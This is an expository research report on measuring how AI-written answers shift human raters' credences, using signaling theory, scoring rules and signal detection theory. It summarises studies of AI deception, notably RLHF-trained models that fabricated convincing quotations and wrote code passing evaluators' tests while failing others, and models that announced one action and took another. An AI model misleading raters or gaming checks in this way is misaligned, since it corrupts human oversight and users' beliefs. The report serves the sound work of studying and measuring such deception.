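# Measuring human raters' credences in AI-generated answers

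## What has to be measured: a reader's belief and its movement toward a false answer

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Reading an answer written by an AI model can change a person's credence in each of the possible answers to the question. Research on deception by AI models depends on this change because, under several definitions, a model deceives someone only if its output moves that person's beliefs toward a false answer. To test such a definition on human readers, a researcher has to know their credences before and after they read the answer, but credences cannot be observed directly.

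Researchers therefore measure credences indirectly. They recruit raters, people who judge a model's answers, and ask them whether an answer is correct or how likely it is to be correct. They can also offer the raters bets, or show them two answers and ask which is better. Researchers then try to infer credences from the responses, and most of the problems arise in this step. The clearest account of what these methods are meant to measure comes from signaling theory, a part of game theory that philosophers and biologists use to study communication.

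### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the sender-receiver game in 1969, and Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Signals*. Nature picks one of several possible states of the world at random. The sender sees which state holds, but the receiver sees only the sender's signal. The receiver then chooses an act, and what each player gets depends on both the act and the state. In an example from *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019), a husband phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet, then decides from her reply whether to take an umbrella.

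That couple wants the same thing. A used-car salesman and a customer do not, and games with opposed interests are where deception comes in.

Neither player in the game needs to have a mind. Skyrms wanted a theory that would also cover signaling between bacteria, so he measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities, regardless of what anyone meant by it. The game therefore suits language models, whose intentions are disputed. The model is the sender, its answer is the signal and the rater is the receiver. On a multiple-choice question, the states are "option A is correct", "option B is correct" and so on. For a human rater, it is natural to interpret the game's probabilities as the rater's own credences, though the theory does not require this. The rater's shift in a state is then their credence in that state after reading the answer minus their credence in it before.

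One mismatch is that Lewis's sender always sees the true state, whereas a language model may be wrong about which option is correct. This does not affect the receiver's side of the game. A rater's belief moves just as far when a mistaken model persuades them of option B as when a better-informed model does.

A shift in a reader's belief toward something false is also different from a false statement, so counting false statements in the output does not measure it. Skyrms and Barrett distinguish the content of a signal from the information it carries. When a used-car salesman calls a car "mechanically sound", the phrase keeps its usual meaning, but a customer who knows how salesmen talk learns little from it. Similarly, a model can write a false answer that changes no one's belief, or a string of true sentences that leaves readers believing something false.

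### Misleading signals and deceptive ones

Much of this literature starts from a definition in the finished version of Skyrms's book, published in 2010. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (Peter, not David) quote the definition in full before arguing against it. A signal is misleading if it moves the probability of some state in the wrong direction, either by lowering the probability of the state that holds or by raising the probability of a state that does not. Deception also requires that the sender send the misleading signal systematically and that the signal benefit the sender at the receiver's expense.

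To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have received if the receiver had known the true state. In the book's main example, a fully informed receiver would choose an act that pays the receiver 10 and the sender 2. The sender instead uses one signal for two states, so the receiver cannot tell them apart and chooses a compromise act that pays the receiver 8 and the sender 10. Compared with full information, the sender gains 8 and the receiver loses 2.

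Fallis and Lewis criticize both halves of the benefit condition. They would drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good and because the listener's loss doesn't help explain why the sender sends the signal. They also find the test for the sender's benefit too easy to pass. In one of their games, a misleading signal counts as benefiting the sender because it yields a payoff of 4, compared with 0 for full disclosure. But an uninformative signal would have yielded 12, so the misleading signal looks like an accident. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, accepts the definition but argues that signals that meet it can belong to an arrangement that balances the two players' interests evenly, so "deceptive" in this sense need not mean exploitative.

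Work on AI has adopted the general form of this account. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a large survey of the field, call a model's signal deceptive when the receiver forms a belief, acts reasonably on it, and the act brings the model an actual or potential gain. The definition doesn't require intention. Their formal condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, which could itself be mistaken, while their summary refers to false beliefs. The two are equivalent only when the model has the right answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that behavioral definitions of this kind also set aside why the model produced the output. A language model can repeat a common misconception because its training made that continuation likely, rather than because the statement will mislead.

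Experiments have mostly assumed what the recipient of a message believes. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play two-player games in which the model could message the other player in its own words. They counted how often a model announced one action and took the other. In their definition of deception, which they adapted from research on animal behavior, the recipient is credulous and rational and acts on the message. This is a reasonable way to study the sender, but it doesn't measure any recipient's beliefs.

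Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment. It takes the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth after a conversation, subtracts the distance before it, and divides the result by the number of the speaker's utterances. They compared it with four other measures, using 60 dialogues that 20 people had rated for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.79. An older measure, which adds up the size of every belief change regardless of direction, reached 0.74. But the listener was itself a language model, and a language model also estimated the listener's beliefs. The human raters judged only how deceptive the dialogues looked from outside. The correlation is therefore evidence that the measure matches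 human judgments of deception, but not that human readers' beliefs would have moved as the simulated listener's did.

### When a false option gains and the reader still learns something

Researchers must define which changes in belief count as movement in the wrong direction before they can measure it. This is surprisingly hard when a question has more than two possible answers.

Suppose a question has three options, of which only A is correct, and a rater starts with a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in each of B and C. The model's answer shows that C is impossible and gives a weak argument that favors A slightly over B. The rater's credences are now 0.6 in A, 0.4 in B and 0 in C. The answer was misleading by the second clause of Skyrms's definition because it raised the rater's credence in B, which is false, by 0.1, even though the rater also ruled out C and became more confident in A.

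Fallis and Lewis make the objection with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your credences go from one third each to one half, one half and zero. Your credence in one false location has gone up, but nobody would say that looking under the cup misled you. They add that a change in credences and its exact reversal can both count as misleading, which is a sign that the definition is wrong. Suppose the first of three states is true. A move from one third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 counts as misleading because credence in the second state rises, and the move back counts as misleading because credence in the third state rises.

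On their alternative, a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the credences as a whole less accurate. There are several measures of inaccuracy. The Brier rule squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. The logarithmic rule uses only the credence in the true state and takes minus its logarithm. Lower is better on both. In the three-option case the Brier score falls from 0.54 to 0.32 and the logarithmic score, to base 2, from 1.32 to 0.74, so the answer did not mislead.

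Fallis and Lewis decline to choose between the rules, and often the choice makes no difference. Martínez gives a case where the receiver's credence in the true state falls from one third to 0.3, while credence in one false state rises to 0.7 and credence in the other drops to zero. The receiver ends up further from the truth under the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and the spherical rule, which is also standard.

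The logarithmic and Brier scores can move in opposite directions, though. Suppose a rater gives 0.1 to the correct option A, 0.5 to B and 0.4 to C, and then learns only that C is impossible. Keeping A and B in the same ratio gives about 0.17, 0.83 and 0. The logarithmic score improves, but the Brier score gets worse, from 1.22 to 1.39, because so much credence is now on a single wrong option. Fallis and Lewis argue that the Brier rule is a poor measure because eliminating a falsehood improves one's position. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, replies that this conclusion is hasty. Since the dispute is unresolved, a researcher who uses questions with three or more options would do well to choose the scoring rule before looking at the data.

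The accuracy-based definition has its own counterintuitive result, which Fallis and Lewis accept. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus and eat the males that come. Most people would call this deception. But once both sides' behavior has reached equilibrium, the flash rules out only the possibility that neither a mate nor a predator is there, and it raises the probabilities of the two in the same proportion. The male's probabilities have become more accurate, so by this definition the flash does not mislead him. By the same reasoning, an answer would not count as misleading if it ruled out an absurd option and left the reader as undecided as before between the right option and a wrong one.

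The dispute disappears when there are only two options. The reader's credences in them add up to 1, so any credence the true option loses goes to the false one, and the two clauses of Skyrms's definition become a single condition. An answer is then misleading exactly when it raises the reader's credence in the false option. By every reasonable measure of inaccuracy, such an answer also moves the reader further from the truth.

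### Points, bits and log-odds

With two options, the direction of a shift is clear, but its size depends on the unit. The obvious unit is percentage points, in which a rater whose credence goes from 0.50 to 0.70 has moved 20 points.

Skyrms's measure of information works with ratios. The information that a signal carries in favor of a state is

log₂(probability after ÷ probability before),

and the unit is the bit. Doubling a probability counts as one bit in the state's favor and halving it as one bit against. The reason for the logarithm is that it turns multiplication into addition, so that amounts of information add up, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central to technical definitions of information. If one answer takes a reader from 0.2 to 0.4 and a second takes the same reader from 0.4 to 0.8, each has supplied one bit and the pair has supplied two. As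 Martínez sets out, a signal's full informational content is the list of these values, one for each state. In the three-option case above, the list is 0.58 bits for A, 0.42 for B, and minus infinity for C.

Log-odds are the other common unit. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. A shift in base-2 log-odds is the number of times the odds have doubled. With two options, this shift equals the bits in favor of B minus the bits in favor of A. Log-odds are suited to treating an answer as evidence, because a reader who follows Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the same factor for evidence of the same strength, whatever the odds were before.

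These units can rank the same cases differently. Here are three readers whose credence in a false option B goes up:

| Credence in B | Percentage points | Bits in favor of B | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 4 | 2.32 | 2.38 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 20 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 9 | 0.14 | 3.46 |

A different reader moved furthest in each column. The reader who went from 0.90 to 0.99 hardly moved in bits, since the probability grew by only a tenth, but moved furthest in log-odds, since the odds rose from 9:1 to 99:1.

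The best unit depends on the purpose. For someone deciding whether to rely on B with fixed stakes, the expected gain from relying on it changes in proportion to points. Points are also always finite, whereas log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so one rater who claims to be certain can make an average unusable. Bits in favor of B have an upper limit (a reader who starts at 0.5 can gain at most one), but they go to minus infinity if the reader's credence in B falls to zero. Points seem like the safer default for a two-option question on which readers start near 0.5. When a study compares questions with very different starting credences, the choice of unit can determine which model looks worse.

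### A running example: two models that argue for the wrong option

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. Two models each write an answer that argues for B. Ten raters start with a credence of 0.5 in B, as people with no idea might (measuring their real starting credences is a separate problem). After reading Model 1's answer, all ten have a credence of 0.55 in B. If the same ten raters had started at 0.5 and read Model 2's answer instead, six would have ended at 0.95 and four at 0.45.

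| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in B after reading | ten raters at 0.55 | six at 0.95, four at 0.45 |
| Mean credence in B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Mean shift in percentage points | 5 | 25 |
| Mean shift in bits | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Mean shift in doublings of the odds | 0.29 | 2.43 |

The figure in bits for Model 2 is the average of the ten raters' individual movements. The six who believed the answer moved by log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5), about 0.93 bits, and the other four by log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.5), about −0.15 bits, which gives an average of 0.49. Averaging the credences before taking the logarithm would give log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5), or 0.58, though the order makes no difference to the figure in points.

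Model 2 did more damage on average in every unit, from less than four times as much in bits to more than eight times as much in log-odds. But Model 1 misled more people. Its answer misled all ten raters, if only slightly, while Model 2's misled six and moved four a little closer to the truth, perhaps because they saw through the argument. Skyrms's word "systematically" leaves open whether to rank the models by average or head count, so a study should report both. It should also keep the sign of each shift. A measure that ignores direction, like the older one in the comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues, would count the four small moves toward the truth as harm and give Model 2 a score of 29 points instead of 25.

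The example leaves out what either model gains from moving people toward B, so by itself it can show that an answer was misleading but not that it was deceptive. Its credences are also assumed. In a real experiment, the researcher can't observe the 0.55, the 0.95 and the 0.45, only whether raters accept or reject an answer, where they mark a scale, which bets they take, or which of two answers they prefer. Each of the four measures has to infer the numbers in the table from this behavior.

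## Accept or reject: what a yes/no verdict reveals

The simplest way to find out what a rater believes is to ask whether the answer is correct and record a yes or a no. Comparing these verdicts with the truth gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, which is a natural measure of how misleading a model is. But a yes shows only that the rater's credence met some threshold, and that threshold depends on what the rater stands to lose by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one.

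### The threshold behind a verdict

Let p be the rater's credence that the answer is correct. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs the rater L1, that rejecting a right one costs L2, and that correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L1, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × L2. A rater who wants the lower expected cost accepts when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

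p > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2).

The threshold for accepting an answer is a credence of 0.5 if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and 0.75 if it is three times as bad.

Payments can push raters toward a particular threshold. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, paid people $0.25 for each correct verdict on an AI model's answer. Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one therefore each cost a rater $0.25, so someone who cared only about the money would have a threshold of 0.5. People also care about other things, such as not looking gullible, which can shift their threshold. If every verdict earns the same flat fee, the payment doesn't favor any threshold, and the researcher has to guess what the rater's threshold is.

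The guess about the threshold matters a great deal in the running example. Both models argue for the wrong option, B, so a rater accepts the answer when their credence in B is above the threshold. Model 1 left all ten raters with a credence of 0.55 in B, while Model 2 left six at 0.95 and four at 0.45. Six raters therefore accept Model 2's answer whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.6, but the number who accept Model 1's falls from ten to zero.

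| Threshold | Raters who accept Model 1's answer | Raters who accept Model 2's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55, such as 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Between 0.55 and 0.95, such as 0.75 | 0% | 60% |
| Above 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.5, Model 1 looks worse than Model 2, although it moved the average rater's credence by only 5 points, compared with 25 for Model 2. With a threshold of 0.75, Model 1 looks harmless, even though the raters' credences are the same in both rows.

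With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the number of raters who accept the false option matches the number who were misled, ten for Model 1 and six for Model 2. They match only because every rater in this example also started at 0.5. A rater who went from 0.2 to 0.45 would have moved 25 percentage points toward the false option and still rejected it.

Verdicts at many thresholds would reveal much more. If a researcher plots the acceptance rate against the threshold, from 0 to 1, the area under the line is the raters' mean credence. For Model 1, the line stays at 100% up to 0.55 and then drops to zero, so the area is 0.55. For Model 2, it stays at 100% up to 0.45 and at 60% from there to 0.95, so the area is 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.75. An ordinary study of verdicts supplies one point on this line, and the researcher may not know which point it is.

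Offering a third response changes the threshold again. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants chose between using an AI system's prediction and doing more research. If research settles the question at a cost of C, a person should use the prediction only when the expected loss from an error, (1 − p) × L1, is less than C, or when p exceeds 1 − C ÷ L1. If L1 is 10 and C is 2, the threshold is 0.8. Someone at 0.7 would decline the prediction while thinking it probably right, so counting every "more research" as a rejection would understate how many people believed the system. The researchers therefore asked participants who chose research whether they thought the AI was wrong or needed more information themselves.

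Some people also have no opinion until they see a model's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people in which access to AI advice reduced suspended judgment by about 16 percentage points and correct answers by about 18. A forced yes or no hides this change because undecided people have to pick a side from the start.

### More convincing errors or more lenient raters

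If raters accept 30% of one model's wrong answers and 50% of another's, the second model's errors may be harder to spot, or the raters may have said yes more readily. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, is a way to separate these two explanations.

The theory treats a rater as someone who gets an overall impression of how correct each answer seems and says yes when the impression passes a cut-off. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two distributions overlap. In the standard version both are bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their averages in units of that spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, so a negative c means a lenient rater. With H for the share of right answers that raters accept and F for the false positive rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?*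 (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose raters accept 70% of the first model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then d′ is 1.05 and the criterion, c, is 0. Suppose they accept 50% of the second model's wrong answers. If they accept 70% of its right answers, d′ falls to 0.52, so they are worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If they accept 85% of its right answers, d′ is 1.04, almost the same as for the first model, but c has moved to −0.52. The false positive rate is 50% in both cases, so telling them apart also requires the acceptance rate for right answers.

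The criterion is closely related to the threshold on credence. For a rater who weighs the evidence correctly,

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(L1 ÷ L2) × (share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that are right)].

The best criterion depends on how often the model is right, which complicates comparisons between models. Take a rater who has a d′ of 1 and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If half the answers are right, the best criterion is 0 and the rater accepts 31% of the wrong ones. If nine in ten are right, the best criterion is −2.2 and the rater accepts about 96% of the wrong ones. A rater should therefore accept nearly all the errors of a model that is usually right, unless they can spot them fairly well. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of advice-taking, in which accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and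 can harm them when it is less accurate. A high false positive rate can thus reflect a model's good reputation, and experimenters often show equal numbers of right and wrong answers to limit this effect.

Even the acceptance rate for right answers can't show whether raters' credences changed or only their cut-off. If a persuasive style makes every answer seem more probable, right or wrong, both bell curves shift upward by the same amount. The formulas then give the same result as if raters had lowered their cut-off, a more negative c with the same d′. But the style has raised raters' credences in false answers, so by Skyrms's definition those answers are misleading more people or misleading them further.

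*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) includes a relevant control, although its 14 judges were AI models. Plausible explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 11 percentage points on average for right answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones, which registers as a more lenient criterion. But explanation-style text with no content about the particular question made the criterion slightly stricter. So the argument for the specific answer, not just the added length, seems to have caused part of the shift. This looks more like persuasion than leniency.

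In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The criterion was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower for people who saw recommendations from GPT-4 than for people who worked without AI, and sensitivity did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no stricter. Each person made only 20 judgments, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

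### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure misleading answers with human verdicts. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates the ratings. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way might learn to make wrong answers look right. They used Llama 2 for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and are very weak by 2026 standards.

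The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic tasks. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

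Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection. They ran the question-answering experiment twice, once with a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs. In the programming experiment, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

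| Training reward | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the false positive rate rose by between 50% and 62%.

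Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on items that both versions of the model got wrong. This prevents the trained model from looking worse merely because it failed on trickier questions. The restriction is even more useful for the two-option questions, because both models must have argued for the same wrong option, as in the running example.

The paper doesn't report how often evaluators accepted correct outputs, but its other results allow an estimate. Let a be the share of outputs that were correct, H the share of correct outputs that evaluators accepted, and F the share of incorrect outputs they accepted. The approval rate is a × H + (1 − a) × F, and the rate of mistaken verdicts is a × (1 − H) + (1 − a) × F. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a × (2H − 1). Training hardly changed a, which was about one half on the questions, so the change in H there is roughly the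 change in the approval rate minus the change in the rate of mistaken verdicts.

With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and evaluators' mistakes by 15.6, so acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and mistakes by 7.4, so acceptance of right answers rose by about 2 points. In programming, the increases were 14.3 and 14.4 points, so acceptance of right programs barely changed. These estimates are rough because the false positive rates come from a subset of the items, but they still count strongly against leniency as the main explanation. More lenient evaluators would have accepted many more right answers too. Sensitivity seems to have fallen in all three cases.

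Other details fit this reading. The evaluators did not know which version had written an output, and they spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, averaging 558 seconds per program compared with 540 before training. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the false positive rate rose much less.

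The experiment can't show how much belief changed. An increase of 24 points means that 24 more verdicts in every hundred were approvals. The evaluators who gave them may have moved from a credence of 0.45 to 0.55, or from 0.05 to 0.95. The mean credence could even have fallen, as Models 1 and 2 show.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage. The model being trained saw so little of it that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly without that information, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, training with the general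 reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In their reply, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defend the missing passage as a simulation of raters who lack the time to check long documents, and point out that truncation is common in training software.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the human measurements much less, because the evaluators did have the passages and accepted more of the trained model's errors, whatever caused those errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their work doesn't show whether the corrected model would have misled people.

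### What the evaluators' pay encouraged

Wen and colleagues recorded confidence as well as verdicts, but the way they paid evaluators makes it unsafe to read the confidence labels as credences and calculate a mean shift. On the questions, a correct evaluation earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50 regardless of confidence, so evaluators had no financial reason to choose carefully between 75% and 100%.

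In programming, pay did depend on confidence. Evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at 75%. For an incorrect verdict, they earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. They always earned $2 for "unsure". Let p now be the evaluator's credence in their own verdict, which is at least 0.5 if they choose the side they find more probable. The expected payment in dollars is 9p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 8p, at full confidence and 4p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 2p, at 75%.

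| Credence in own verdict | Full confidence | 75% confidence | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.75 | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $9.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

The first two formulas are equal at p = 1/6, but a person's credence in the verdict they think more likely is at least 1/2. Reporting full confidence therefore always gives them the highest expected reward, even if they are guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule (one under which honest reports maximize expected reward). They wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the labels as true probabilities.

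Evaluators used the 75% label even though someone with a credence of 0.75 gave up half of their expected pay by choosing it over full confidence. After RLHF, they marked most of the additional wrong programs they accepted as correct with 75% confidence. Caution about money is a poor explanation, because full confidence risked only one dollar more than the 75% label and could earn five dollars more. Even a person who valued payments by their logarithm, a strong aversion to risk for sums this small, would have done better with full confidence at every credence of 0.5 or higher.

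More likely, some evaluators hadn't worked out the incentives, or they felt uncomfortable claiming certainty about a difficult program. Wen and colleagues suggest something close to the second explanation. If so, the 75% labels may reflect evaluators' actual confidence more than the payments encouraged, though there is no way to tell how much more. Any approval threshold derived from the pay is also less reliable, because people who ignored a difference of several dollars between two labels may also have ignored the money when deciding whether to approve.

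The yes/no verdicts are more reliable than the labels, because choosing the more probable side paid better at either level of confidence. The remaining problem is that a verdict changes only when a label moves into or out of the middle of the scale. When an evaluator moves from "unsure" to 75% on a wrong program, that adds a false positive, but an equal move from 75% to 100% does not.

### Verdicts on newer models

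Palod and colleagues collected verdicts on answers from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model released in 2025. The answers were to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw the answer alone, and others saw it with R1's full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above.

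| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no reasoning, and many more right ones, so their sensitivity was the highest of any group. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. The paper concludes the same about one-sided arguments, which did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about 4 points. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the standard error on each group's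 false positive rate is about 5 points. People who saw arguments both for and against had the lowest false positive rate, but this is suggestive at best.

Their headline measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Unlike the false positive rate, it depends on how many of the answers shown are wrong. It was 40.9% for the group that saw arguments on both sides, but would have been about 7% if nine in ten answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates. Users can estimate from false trust how often the answers they accept will be wrong. It is a poor way to compare how misleading two models' errors are, because it falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if those errors are just as convincing.

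In larger experiments, explanations did raise acceptance of errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgment, evidence and reasoning while checking facts did worse than unaided raters on the items the AI got wrong.

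A study can come closer to measuring changes in credence by asking for a verdict both before and after the AI's answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people abandoned their first choice for the AI's suggestion. Among people with no experience of AI who saw a text explanation, 76.7% switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong. A switch to a wrong suggestion shows that the person's credence crossed their threshold in the wrong direction, which a single verdict can't establish. However, two verdicts can't detect a change in credence that doesn't cross the threshold.

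Several newer studies ask people to check the reasoning instead of the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. The formats that people liked best, such as a plan followed by its execution, led to more "false alarms". A false alarm in that study means seeing an error in sound reasoning, so it corresponds to rejecting a right answer. This report uses "false positive" for the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's output detected fewer flaws in its reasoning. The causation could run either way, since a person who misses a flaw has more reason to agree.

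People judge AI answers much better when they can check the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult the evidence behind each claim, and whether the AI was right accounted for a large part of the variation in whether they followed it (a partial eta squared of 0.50). The false positive rate therefore depends on the raters, the time they have and their access to evidence as well as on the model, so two models' rates are comparable only if those other conditions are the same.

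## Confidence ratings: asking for a probability directly

To collect a confidence rating, the researcher asks raters to state their credence as a number, whereas a verdict shows only whether that credence passed a threshold. In principle, the researcher could recover every credence in the running example this way, but only if raters use the scale as the researcher interprets it and the question is about their own belief.

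### What the marks on a scale mean

The most direct scale runs from 0 to 100. To read a mark of 70 as a credence of 0.7, a researcher must assume that raters know their own credences, report them unchanged, and agree with the researcher about what the two ends mean. The last assumption is easy to overlook. On a probability scale, 0 means that the answer is certainly wrong, but a rater who treats the scale as a confidence scale may mark 0 just to say that they have no idea, which on a two-option question is a credence of 0.5.

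This ambiguity appears in the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students chose one of two answers to each of 30 reasoning questions and marked their confidence in the choice on a slider from 0% to 100%. A student who read the slider as a probability would have stayed at 50% or above, since a lower figure would mean the other answer was more likely. Yet average confidence was 21% on a set of questions selected for low confidence. Jones and colleagues treat 0% as an even chance, so a confidence of c (as a fraction) becomes a credence of (1 + c) ÷ 2 in the chosen answer. If a student goes from 20% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one, their credence in the wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 under this conversion, a shift of 50 points. If the student meant the 80% as an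 ordinary probability, the shift was 40 points. Labeling the ends of the slider "certainly A" and "certainly B" would remove the ambiguity.

Even when a rater's exact numbers are unreliable, a higher number may still indicate a higher credence. A researcher who trusts only this ordering can tell which way each rater moved and count how many moved toward the false option. In the running example, this is enough to show that Model 1 misled ten raters and Model 2 misled six. The researcher can't, however, calculate a mean shift or compare one rater's 70 with another's.

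Agree/disagree scales make this limitation more serious, because nothing on them refers to probability. Raters respond to a statement such as "this answer is correct" on five levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which researchers usually code as 1 to 5 and average. The average can be read as a credence only if the levels are equally spaced in probability and everyone places them at the same points. Suppose that raters "disagree" at a credence of 0.45, choose "neither" at 0.5, "agree" at 0.55 and "strongly agree" at 0.95. All ten of Model 1's raters move from 3 to 4, for a mean of 4. Model 2's raters also start at 3, but six move to 5 and four to 2, for a mean of 3.8. Model 1 now looks slightly worse, although its raters' mean credence rose by only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for Model 2. Every rater's answers are in the right order, so the error comes entirely from the unequal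 spacing.

Raters can also answer in words such as "probable" or "unlikely", but researchers then need a dictionary that turns phrases into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its dictionary from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives mean values for 35 expressions. There is a lot of variation around these means. In studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews, people use and understand "possible" to refer to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to assign numbers, in steps of 5, to 14 such phrases. The group as a whole put the phrases in a sensible order, but a typical person's number for a phrase differed from the group's average by about 9 points.

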